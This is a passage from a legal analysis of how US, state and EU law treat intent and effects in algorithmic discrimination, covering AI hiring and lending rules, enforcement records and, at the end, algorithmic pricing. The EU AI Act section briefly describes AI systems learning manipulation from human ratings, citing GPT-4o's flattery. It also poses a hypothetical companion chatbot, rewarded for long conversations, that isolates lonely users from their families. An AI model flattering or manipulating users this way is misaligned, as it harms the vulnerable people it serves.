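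The stricter approach to causation has better support, because Congress left that part of *Wards Cove* in place and the Supreme Court stressed it again in its 2015 housing decision. Support for the third correction is mixed. Four justices had called for equally effective alternatives in 1988, and the Court adopted their view in *Wards Cove*. But the 1991 Act requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*.

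The factual claim about quotas is also uncertain. The office doesn't estimate how often employers use race to avoid disparate impact cases, and *Ricci* gives employers a strong reason not to. But few employers would admit to it, so a lack of documented cases is weak evidence that the practice is rare.

CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines*, a note from an employers' association, explains that the opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts. Applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, though employers will probably cite the opinion against them. The office also expressly leaves age discrimination aside, because age classifications receive less constitutional scrutiny than racial ones. Its argument therefore does not cover the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday*.

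### Knowing about a disparity and keeping the tool

The Supreme Court's usual definition of discriminatory intent comes from *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans priority for many civil service jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, earned the second-highest score for a job with the state's dental examiners but dropped to sixth, behind five male veterans. She argued that the disadvantage to women was so obvious that the legislature must have intended it.

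The Court disagreed, holding that discriminatory purpose means more than awareness of the consequences. The decision-maker must have "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action at least partly "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its harm to a group. The Court accepted that an inevitable effect can support a strong inference that the decision-maker wanted it. But that inference was not enough here, because Massachusetts had an obvious reason to reward veterans and the law also disadvantaged many men who had not served.

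*Feeney* distinguished acting because of an effect from acting in spite of it. The case interpreted the Constitution, which binds governments, but lawyers use the same distinction when they argue about private employers and lenders. Intent in this sense requires what the Model Penal Code calls purpose, and knowledge is not enough. Suppose the lender from the earlier example calculates the gap in its approval rates and keeps its model because the model predicts default well. The lender knows about the gap but keeps the model in spite of it, so an intent claim would probably fail on these facts alone.

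Proving wilful blindness would not help the applicants either, because it can only substitute for knowledge, and under *Feeney* even actual knowledge is not enough to prove intent. Under this kind of intent standard, a lender that never tests its model is in much the same position as one that tests it and does nothing about the results.

Other evidence could change the outcome. For example, a manager might have written that the model was useful for keeping certain neighbourhoods out of the loan book. Or the lender's engineers might have found that removing the postcode narrowed the gap without making predictions worse. If the lender kept the postcode anyway, it could no longer justify that choice by accuracy, and a court would want to know what other reason it had.

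### What a disparity reveals about a learned model

Disparities are thought to help reveal intent through a process of elimination. A person who writes a hiring rule usually has a reason for it, so if no legitimate reason fits, a court can infer an illegitimate one. With a learned model, there is almost always another explanation, that the pattern improved the model's score in training. The resulting disparity is good evidence about the repayment records but little evidence of anyone's motives.

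The easier business defence would therefore protect most learned models. A model that predicts default better than chance is a rational way to choose borrowers. Even a hiring model that merely copies past recruiters' shortlists might pass, since saving recruiters' time is a valid business purpose. The stricter rule on causation would also make it harder for applicants to sue, because they would need plausible facts about the model's effects before they had access to the firm's data. Even if they challenge the whole process, they must show that it caused the disparity.

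Proof of an equally effective alternative is more promising for plaintiffs, because equally accurate models with different disparities are common and often easy to find. A firm that receives an equally accurate model with less disparity and refuses to use it looks like the employer in the Office of Legal Counsel's theory, since there are few innocent reasons to refuse an alternative with no drawbacks. But under the same opinion, even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance, so the firm can say it refused the new model because its lawyers feared that accepting it would be illegal. If judges accept that explanation, the refusal is no longer evidence of a discriminatory motive, and the theory would rarely apply to a learned proxy.

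Under an intent requirement, a lender that used postcodes *because* they tracked ethnicity would still be liable, if the evidence came to light. Applicants who suffered the same harm from a lender that used postcodes for another reason would have no claim.

Defenders of the intent standard can accept this result. They hold that the wrong in discrimination is treating someone worse because of race, and that an unequal outcome nobody sought is a different problem. Unequal schools, wealth and health produce many such outcomes, and it is odd to make a lender pay to correct inequalities it did not create. A legislature could instead use taxes to fund schools or subsidise loans openly, without asking private firms to monitor race. The remedy may also be unfair. In the earlier hiring example, some suitable applicants from group A would lose their places if the employer switched models, though none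 of them had discriminated against anyone.

These are good reasons not to accuse the first lender of racism, but a court can order a firm to change a practice without making that accusation. Neither the lender nor an applicant wrongly classed as a bad risk can control the postcode's history, but the lender can retrain its model. The Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision also described detecting hidden prejudice as only one of the roles of disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that when the EEOC decided to stop investigating disparate impact complaints, Kalpana Kotagal, its only Democratic appointee, raised concerns about the growing use of AI in employment decisions and the biases such tools can contain. If employers increasingly rely on systems that have no motives, an agency that looks only for intentional discrimination will find fewer violations.

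### Does changing a model treat people by race?

Much therefore depends on whether a firm may lawfully choose a model because it produces a smaller disparity. In the hiring example, the employer could switch to an equally accurate model that advanced fewer people from group A and more from group B. The Office of Legal Counsel's view is that switching to change the racial balance would be discrimination against group A.

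Critics of this view distinguish between ways of changing a model. An employer could set a lower passing score for one racial group, but that would judge individuals by race, and the 1991 Act forbids it for employment tests. It could instead drop an input, predict a better measure of job performance, or train the same kind of model sixty times and keep the version with the smallest gap between groups. In the last case, the employer uses racial data to compare the models, but the model it chooses applies the same rule to everyone and never receives an applicant's race. Some methods fall in between, such as adding a penalty for racial disparity to the training objective, which lets race shape the rule even though the finished model does not use it as an input.

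*Ricci* gives these critics some support. The Court wrote that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. New Haven erred by discarding results after firefighters had studied, sat the exams and passed. Pauline Kim, an American law professor, argued in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the ruling does not stop an employer from checking a model for bias and revising it for future applicants. This argument is strongest before deployment, when nobody has yet earned a place under the model, and weaker if the employer rescores people it has already told they passed.

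*Feeney* can also support the critics. An employer that replaces its model to remove an unnecessary barrier to group B accepts a disadvantage to group A, but it acts in spite of that disadvantage, not because of it. The office would answer that when places are limited, helping one group and holding back another are the same decision. That is nearly true in this example, where the total number of people advanced rises only from 480 to 490, but less true in lending, where a more accurate model can approve more people from both groups.

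### Direct discrimination without a bad motive

British and EU law can sometimes avoid the question of motive without relying on an effects standard. Under their rule against *direct discrimination*, courts consider whether someone was treated worse because of a protected trait, and an innocent motive is no defence. In the leading British case, *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James and his wife were both 61, but he had to pay 75p and she did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found direct discrimination because James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

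Under American law, a policy that openly uses sex is intentional discrimination even if the motive is kind. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled against Johnson Controls, a battery maker that had barred fertile women from jobs involving lead in order to protect unborn children. Similarly, an American lender that fed race into its model could not defend itself by saying that it only wanted accurate predictions. Cases are harder when the model learns to use a substitute for race by itself.

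In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that lawyers have been too quick to treat biased algorithms only as indirect discrimination. If a model marks people down for something inseparable from a protected trait, they argue, its deployer may be discriminating directly, even though nobody chose the criterion. This could happen with a tool like the one Amazon abandoned for recruitment, which had learned from past CVs to penalise the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to downgrade graduates of two women's colleges. The classification matters because, except in age cases, an employer generally cannot justify direct discrimination, even by showing that the penalty improved predictions.

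This approach probably covers only a minority of learned proxies. In the lending example, postcode tracks ethnicity far too loosely to be treated as equivalent to it, so the claim would be for indirect discrimination. A model that predicts ethnicity almost perfectly by combining hundreds of weak signals would be harder to classify.

British courts also find direct discrimination where a neutral criterion is not the real reason for a decision and a protected trait influenced the decision-maker, even unconsciously. That test is hard to apply to software because it depends on a person's thinking. A claimant could point to the recruiters whose biased decisions the model learned to copy, but the courts have not yet decided whether the recruiters' bias would count as the deployer's.

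### The American retreat from effects standards

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion is part of a wider campaign against disparate impact liability. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end that liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). A president cannot repeal a statute by order, so agencies have been changing their own rules and enforcement.

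These changes go furthest under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department removed the effects provisions from its Title VI rules in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department followed in July. Private plaintiffs have been unable to enforce such provisions since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so once an agency drops them, nobody can apply an effects standard under its Title VI rules.

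In housing, the effects standard comes from the Fair Housing Act itself, as the Supreme Court interpreted it in 2015. In January, HUD (2026), the US housing department, proposed deleting its disparate-impact rules and leaving the subject to the courts. In August, it also proposed changing its Title VI rules. Neither proposal would stop a tenant from suing under the Act.

The law on credit is less clear because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has dropped its effects test, but Greenberg Traurig warns in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may disagree with the bureau's reading of the law. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community lenders and developers challenged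 the new rule in federal court, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

In October 2026, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening job applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths guideline. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Employers would still need a way to judge whether a disparity is large enough to cause legal trouble, and courts could still use statistical tests.

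Some states are moving in the opposite direction. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025 that covers automated decisions in lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule violates equal protection because race-conscious lending is the surest way to comply. It also says the rule lets plaintiffs rely on census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and on gaps that need not be large or statistically meaningful. If that is accurate, New Jersey's rule is more exposed to the quota argument than Title VII, which normally requires a significant disparity among the people a practice affects.

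### Two Supreme Court cases on neutral rules

The Supreme Court has recently moved towards the Justice Department's view in voting law. In 1982, Congress amended the Voting Rights Act to forbid voting rules with discriminatory results, whatever their purpose. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court held that this provision imposes liability only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan compared the new burden to a requirement to prove discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel asks courts to reinterpret Title VII in the same way. *Callais* makes that reading more plausible, because the Court read an inference of intent into a statute about results. But Title VII spells out who must prove what at each step, which leaves judges less room to change the test.

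On 19 October 2026 the Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, which concerns selective public schools in Maryland. The admissions rules do not mention race, but the plaintiff says that the county adopted them to reduce the share of Asian American students. The Court will decide whether a plaintiff who claims intentional racial discrimination in such a policy must also prove a particular effect, namely that the targeted group won a smaller share of the places than its share of the applications.

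The lower courts ruled for the county because Asian American students made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, objects that this would let a government deliberately reduce a group's admissions as long as the group's share of those admitted at least matched its share of applicants. The objection is serious because any student the county excluded because of race would have suffered the same wrong no matter how many others from the same group got in. PRRAC (2026), a civil rights group that supports the county's policies, points out that a lower court could still uphold them even if the plaintiff wins on this question.

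The answer could affect employers that look for less discriminatory models, although the case is about the Constitution and public schools. In the hiring example, group A makes up half of the applicants and would still receive 55% of the places under the replacement model. Under the lower courts' approach, its members could not challenge the switch, because the group's share of places would still exceed its share of applicants. If the Supreme Court rejects that approach and courts apply its reasoning to employment, an applicant from group A would need to prove only that the employer changed models for racial reasons and that they lost a place as a result. The employer's records of its search for a smaller disparity would be the obvious evidence.

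## What happened when lawmakers wrote each standard into AI rules?

Lawmakers writing AI rules can choose a standard explicitly instead of waiting for courts to extend an old one, and they have tried most of the options. Texas requires intent, while Illinois and New Jersey use effects-based standards. Colorado combined an effects-based definition of discrimination with a duty of reasonable care, then repealed the law before it took effect. The European Union bans some kinds of manipulation whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour. New York City requires employers to measure effects but does not make them liable based on the results.

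### Texas: intent, and sometimes sole intent

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its discrimination clause bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". A disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate", but the state can still use it alongside other evidence, such as a revealing email. This is roughly the standard in American constitutional law after *Feeney*. A lender would break the Texas rule if it chose postcodes because they tracked ethnicity, but not if its model learned the same pattern from repayment records.

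In practice, both lenders might avoid liability under the act. It treats a federally insured bank as compliant if the bank obeys the banking laws, and it exempts insurers that are subject to statutes on unfair discrimination.

Texas first considered a different bill, HB 1709. According to Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be...Texas*, that bill was much broader and died in committee, and its sponsor, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, came back with a "heavily watered-down version".

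The act's other prohibitions also depend on intent, to varying degrees. A person may not develop or deploy AI in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" suicide, violence or crime. If a chatbot had merely learned in training to agree with suicidal users, its developer would fall outside this clause. Two further clauses require *sole* intent. One covers systems meant to infringe constitutional rights, and the other covers systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. That is a stricter test than purpose in the Model Penal Code, because a developer could argue that it had a second aim, such as making money. (A court might answer that profit was only the reason for the intent.)

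Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act, and private individuals cannot sue under it. Before suing, the attorney general must send the firm a written notice and wait 60 days, and cannot sue if the firm fixes the violation in that time and documents how. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. If the attorney general recommends it, a state agency can also suspend the licence of a firm that a court has found in violation.

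A firm has a defence if somebody else used its system in a prohibited way, or if it discovered the violation through outside feedback, its own testing, or an internal review while following a recognised risk framework. The second defence gives firms some reason to test, but it fits awkwardly with an intent standard, because a firm that set out to discriminate would have little need of a test to discover it. It would be most useful to a company whose employee or supplier had built in the discrimination without telling anyone. The act also presumes that defendants used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", although its discrimination clause doesn't require any care.

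Job applicants may have trouble getting an investigation started. The act lets the attorney general demand documents after a complaint arrives through an online consumer form, and it defines a consumer as someone acting in an individual or household context, not an employment one. Read literally, this definition excludes someone an AI system rejected for a job.

### Colorado's duty of care

By contrast, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which the use of AI results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected trait. This definition did not require intent, but the word "unlawful" carried over the tests in existing law, so a disparity that an employer or lender could justify would not have counted.

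The act required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems were those that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Causing discrimination was not by itself a violation. The act therefore defined the harm by its effects but used an objective standard to decide who was liable.

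The lender from the earlier example would have had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of any substantial change to the model. The assessment had to analyse foreseeable risks of discrimination and describe what the lender had done about them. A separate annual review had to check that the system was not causing discrimination. To do all this, the lender would probably have had to calculate its approval rates, which were 36% for minority applicants and 92% for the others.

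A developer that discovered its system had probably caused discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of. Firms that followed the act's procedures would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. Others would have faced penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026).

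### Why the 2024 act never took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 but added a statement of his "reservations" about its effect on innovation. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that five other leading Colorado Democrats had similar concerns and pressed the legislature for a delay. One was Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law. In its complaint against the state, xAI (2026) quotes Weiser calling the bill "really problematic". At a special session in August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 but did not change its substance.

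Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the law on 9 April 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *xAI v. Weiser*, lists claims under the Constitution's guarantees of free speech, due process and equal protection, and its limits on state interference with interstate commerce. xAI argued, among other things, that the law would force it to make its Grok model promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice.

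The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes this as the first time the Trump administration has gone to court to limit state regulation of AI. In a press release, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting discrimination that advances "diversity". In its court filing, the department predicted that deployers would adjust their systems until disparities disappeared, and that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

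This is the quota argument from the dispute over Title VII, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses here. A nervous firm might well have treated any disparity as a legal risk. But the act required only reasonable care against *unlawful* impact, so a firm with a sound business reason for a disparity did not need to remove it. The diversity exemption was also narrower than the Justice Department's objection suggests. It covered systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, not systems that selected people from the pool by race. Even so, inviting some people to apply because of their race is a racial classification, and a court could have found the exemption unconstitutional while leaving the rest of the law in place.

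No court ruled on any of this. Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause because the legislature seemed likely to rewrite the law, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it on 27 April. The order barred the attorney general from starting any enforcement, including investigations, over violations that occurred up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The legislature then replaced the act, and Polis signed the new version on 14 May, about six weeks before the old one was due to take effect. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both, saying of the first that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal aimed at state AI laws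 singled out the original Colorado act in July, after the state had repealed it.

### The replacement leaves discrimination to existing law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It no longer contains a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. It also drops the required impact assessments and risk management programmes. The remaining duties mostly concern information and review. A deployer must tell people that it uses automated technology to influence important decisions about them. If the outcome is bad for someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. That person can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

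A rejected borrower would learn more than before about their own case, including the types and sources of data behind the decision. They still would not see the approval rates of different groups, which they would need to show a disparate impact. They also could not use the right to correct data to change a prediction or score, or a postcode that is already accurate.

The most important section for liability covers discrimination claims under existing state law, chiefly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. It confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable when automated technology materially influences a decision. This would have simplified *Mobley v. Workday*, where the judge had to decide whether a software vendor could count as an employer's agent. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer had intended, marketed or contracted for. Complying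 with the new act is not a defence to a discrimination claim, and a deployer cannot argue that the technology made the decision. California's AB 316 similarly rules out a defence that the AI acted autonomously.

Under the section, the existing statute determines whether a claimant must prove intent or can rely on effects. Colorado's courts often look to federal precedent when they interpret state discrimination law, so the federal dispute over disparate impact could affect claims in Colorado.

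Fault also matters when a court divides damages between a developer and its customer. Bloomberg Government reports that Polis's March 2026 draft would have made the developer liable if the customer used its tool as designed, and the customer liable otherwise. Under the final act, courts must allocate fault between them according to their "relative fault for the violation". Suppose a hiring model unlawfully screens out older applicants, and a court awards them $1 million. If the vendor knew that its training data reproduced biased shortlists and the employer ignored the vendor's instructions for monitoring the tool, the court would have to compare those failings, even if the applicants never had to prove either firm's intent. It is less clear how the court should divide the damages if both firms were careful.

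Under Colorado's replacement act, a developer or deployer cannot use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other, though it can buy insurance. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that these liability rules may push firms towards the governance measures that the legislature deleted. That is plausible for vendors, many of whom have relied on customers to carry the risk, but nobody can test it until the act takes effect.

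Only the attorney general can enforce the duties on notices, records and review. Until 2030, firms generally get 60 days to fix a violation, but the attorney general can deny this period to a firm that broke the rules knowingly or repeatedly. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the attorney general's office has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them or binding itself to the promise. So intent may decide which firms the state pursues, although most of the duties don't depend on it.

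The state's enforcement effort will probably be small at first. The act gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for 2026–27, on the assumption that the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the act applies to organisations of every size, including nonprofits.

Weiser may not be able to enforce the act in January, because the April order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same legislative session. xAI can ask for an injunction until 28 days after the implementing rules are finally adopted, and the docket listed no such request by 16 November. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the rules. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, suggests the rewrite may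 have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, in which case the order could end without a ruling on the merits. The order restrains only the attorney general's enforcement of the AI law, so applicants can still bring their own claims under the Anti-Discrimination Act.

### Illinois and New Jersey: effects standards in force

While federal agencies were retreating from disparate impact, two states wrote it into rules that cover AI. Illinois's HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids employers to use AI that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI in these decisions, and may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes.

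The law leaves some questions for courts to settle. It has no separate defence of business necessity, so an employer would have to argue that a job-related disparity is not "discrimination". The zip code clause raises the same question about learned proxies as the new federal credit rule, though the effects clause might cover an employer whose model merely learned to rely on zip codes. The law covers only employment, so it would not apply to lending.

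Unlike Texas, Illinois lets individuals pursue these claims. They first file a charge with the state's human rights department, which normally has a year to investigate, and can then go to court. A published decision in the law's first year would therefore have been quick.

New Jersey's rules are broader, covering housing, lending and other services as well as jobs. They took effect in December 2025 under the state's long-standing Law Against Discrimination. A practice with a disparate impact is unlawful unless it is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest and no alternative that discriminates less would achieve that interest. The state's Division on Civil Rights had already warned in January 2025 guidance that a firm can be liable for an algorithm's effects without intending them, even if another company built the tool. Under these rules, the first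 lender would have to defend its model with evidence about defaults and alternatives. The Mortgage Bankers Association's lawsuit against the rules could still change that.

### "The objective, or the effect" in the EU

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans practices that the EU considers too harmful. Its manipulation clause, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and do so "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. The clause applies only if the technique also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

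A regulator can prove either the objective or the effect. But the word "purposefully" seems to bring intent back in, because it describes the technique. The European Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, largely reject that reading. They treat a technique as purposeful if it is designed to undermine people's free choice or objectively aims to. They also accept that a system may learn manipulative behaviour that nobody wanted, either from its training data or because manipulation earned better human ratings. GPT-4o's flattery developed in a way that closely resembles the human ratings route.

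The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* turn this into something like a duty of care for providers, the companies that build AI systems. Under the guidelines, providers must not market systems that are "reasonably likely to behave" in a prohibited way, and they are expected to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against reasonably foreseeable harm. Deployers must not use a system in a prohibited way or bypass its safeguards. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret Article 5.

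Suppose a company rewards its companion chatbot for long conversations, and the chatbot learns to tell lonely users that their families don't care about them. Some users cut off their relatives and stop taking their medication. In Texas, the company would break the manipulation clause only if it had intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. In the EU, a regulator could argue that the chatbot used a manipulative technique with the effect of distorting those users' behaviour, but the regulator would still have to connect the technique to their decisions and show that the harm was significant.

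The difference in drafting is even clearer in the two laws' rules on social scoring. Both concern systems that classify people by behaviour or personal characteristics, and both describe unfavourable treatment that occurs in an unrelated context or is out of proportion to the behaviour. The EU's rule covers private firms and requires only that the score lead to such treatment. Texas limits its rule to government bodies that act "with the intent to calculate or assign a social score". Neither rule is likely to ban the lender's model, because the Commission treats ordinary credit scoring as a high-risk use, which the AI Act regulates but does not prohibit.

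The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but regulators gained enforcement powers only on 2 August that year, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. National authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The size of the fine depends partly on whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. People affected by a prohibited system can ask a national court for an injunction, but the act gives them no express right to damages.

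### New York City: measuring without liability

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

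Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the earlier hiring example could publish its ratio of 0.60 and keep using the model. But publishing it would give rejected applicants their first piece of evidence for a disparate impact case under Title VII. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Fines can accumulate daily, but an employer with poor results may still decide that it is cheaper not to publish.

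For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean that most hiring tools are fair, or that employers with bad results did not publish their audits.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools. The city's rules also cover a tool only if it replaces human judgment or dominates the decision, for example by outweighing every other factor. Employers decide whether their own tools meet that test, and outsiders cannot tell which firms are exempt and which are ignoring the law. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and likewise found that vague definitions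 had left employers, vendors and auditors to decide what the law meant in practice.

Official auditors, who had more access, found weak enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's 311 helpline about automated hiring tools never reached the department.

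### Enforcement so far

Very little enforcement of any of these rules had become public by 6 December 2026.

| Rule | In force | Who can enforce it | Public enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | January 2026 | Attorney general | No known lawsuit or penalty |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Never | Attorney general | None |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Due January 2027 | Attorney general; claimants use existing discrimination law | None yet |
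| Illinois HB 3773 | January 2026 | State human rights department, individuals | No known ruling |
| New Jersey's rules | December 2025 | State civil rights division, individuals | No known ruling on an AI system |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | National authorities; individuals seeking injunctions | No known fine |
| Local Law 144 | Enforced from July 2023 | City consumer and worker protection department | Two complaints and one finding of non-compliance by mid-2025 |

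These low counts cannot show which standard works better. Most of the rules are less than a year old, and discrimination cases are slow, as *Mobley v. Workday* demonstrates. In Texas, a firm could also receive a notice, fix the problem within 60 days and never appear in any public record, because the act does not require the attorney general to publish notices. Outsiders should be able to see the number of lawsuits and cure periods in Colorado, where the attorney general will have to report both each year from January 2028.

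Local Law 144 is the only one of these rules with an independent check on its enforcement figures. The city found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller found at least 17 among the same companies, so the number of violations on record depended heavily on how thoroughly the enforcer looked.

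## How does competition law judge algorithms that set prices or rank rivals?

Under competition law, a claimant who challenges joint conduct by several firms must first prove that they agreed to it, which depends partly on their state of mind. Courts then condemn some agreements because of their nature and others only because of their effects. When one dominant firm acts alone, there is no agreement to prove, so courts focus on what the firm did and how that affected competition.

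### Agreement, object and effect

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 and Article 101 of the EU treaty both deal with joint conduct. American courts require an agreement, which they have described as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Article 101 also covers *concerted practices*, in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. Two bakeries break the law if they agree to raise the price of a loaf to $5, but not if each does so separately because flour costs more, even though customers pay the same in both cases.

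US courts condemn price-fixing among competitors *per se*, so the claimant need not prove that it harmed competition or was meant to. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing harm to competition against benefits such as greater efficiency. EU law similarly separates agreements whose *object* is to restrict competition from those that restrict it only in *effect*. EU courts determine an agreement's object mainly from its terms, aims and economic context, and can find it restrictive without proof of what anyone intended. US criminal law, however, does require intent. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that a criminal conviction under the Sherman Act requires it, although knowing that harm to competition would probably follow can be enough.

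Section 2 of the Sherman Act and Article 102 of the EU treaty apply to powerful firms acting alone. Being dominant is legal under both, so the claimant must point to conduct that excludes rivals or exploits customers. Section 2 also forbids attempts to monopolise, for which the claimant must prove a specific intent to gain monopoly power. Intent matters less once a firm has a monopoly because, as Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1945, "no monopolist monopolizes unconscious of what he is doing", though that assumption is less safe when algorithms set some of the prices.

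### Two groups of hotels with the same software

Rivals can coordinate without speaking to each other if they all follow the same adviser. Lawyers call this a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy. The adviser is the hub, its contracts with the firms are the spokes, and the rim is an agreement among the firms themselves, without which there are only separate contracts.

Claimants rarely have direct evidence of a rim, so courts infer one from parallel conduct together with *plus factors*. These include a motive to conspire, behaviour that would be against a firm's interests unless its rivals did the same, and signs that the firms exchanged information or assurances.

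Two federal appeals courts have considered Cendyn's pricing software, which forecasts demand for hotel rooms and recommends prices. Guests sued hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City that had used the software, alleging in both cases that hotels followed its recommendations 90% of the time.

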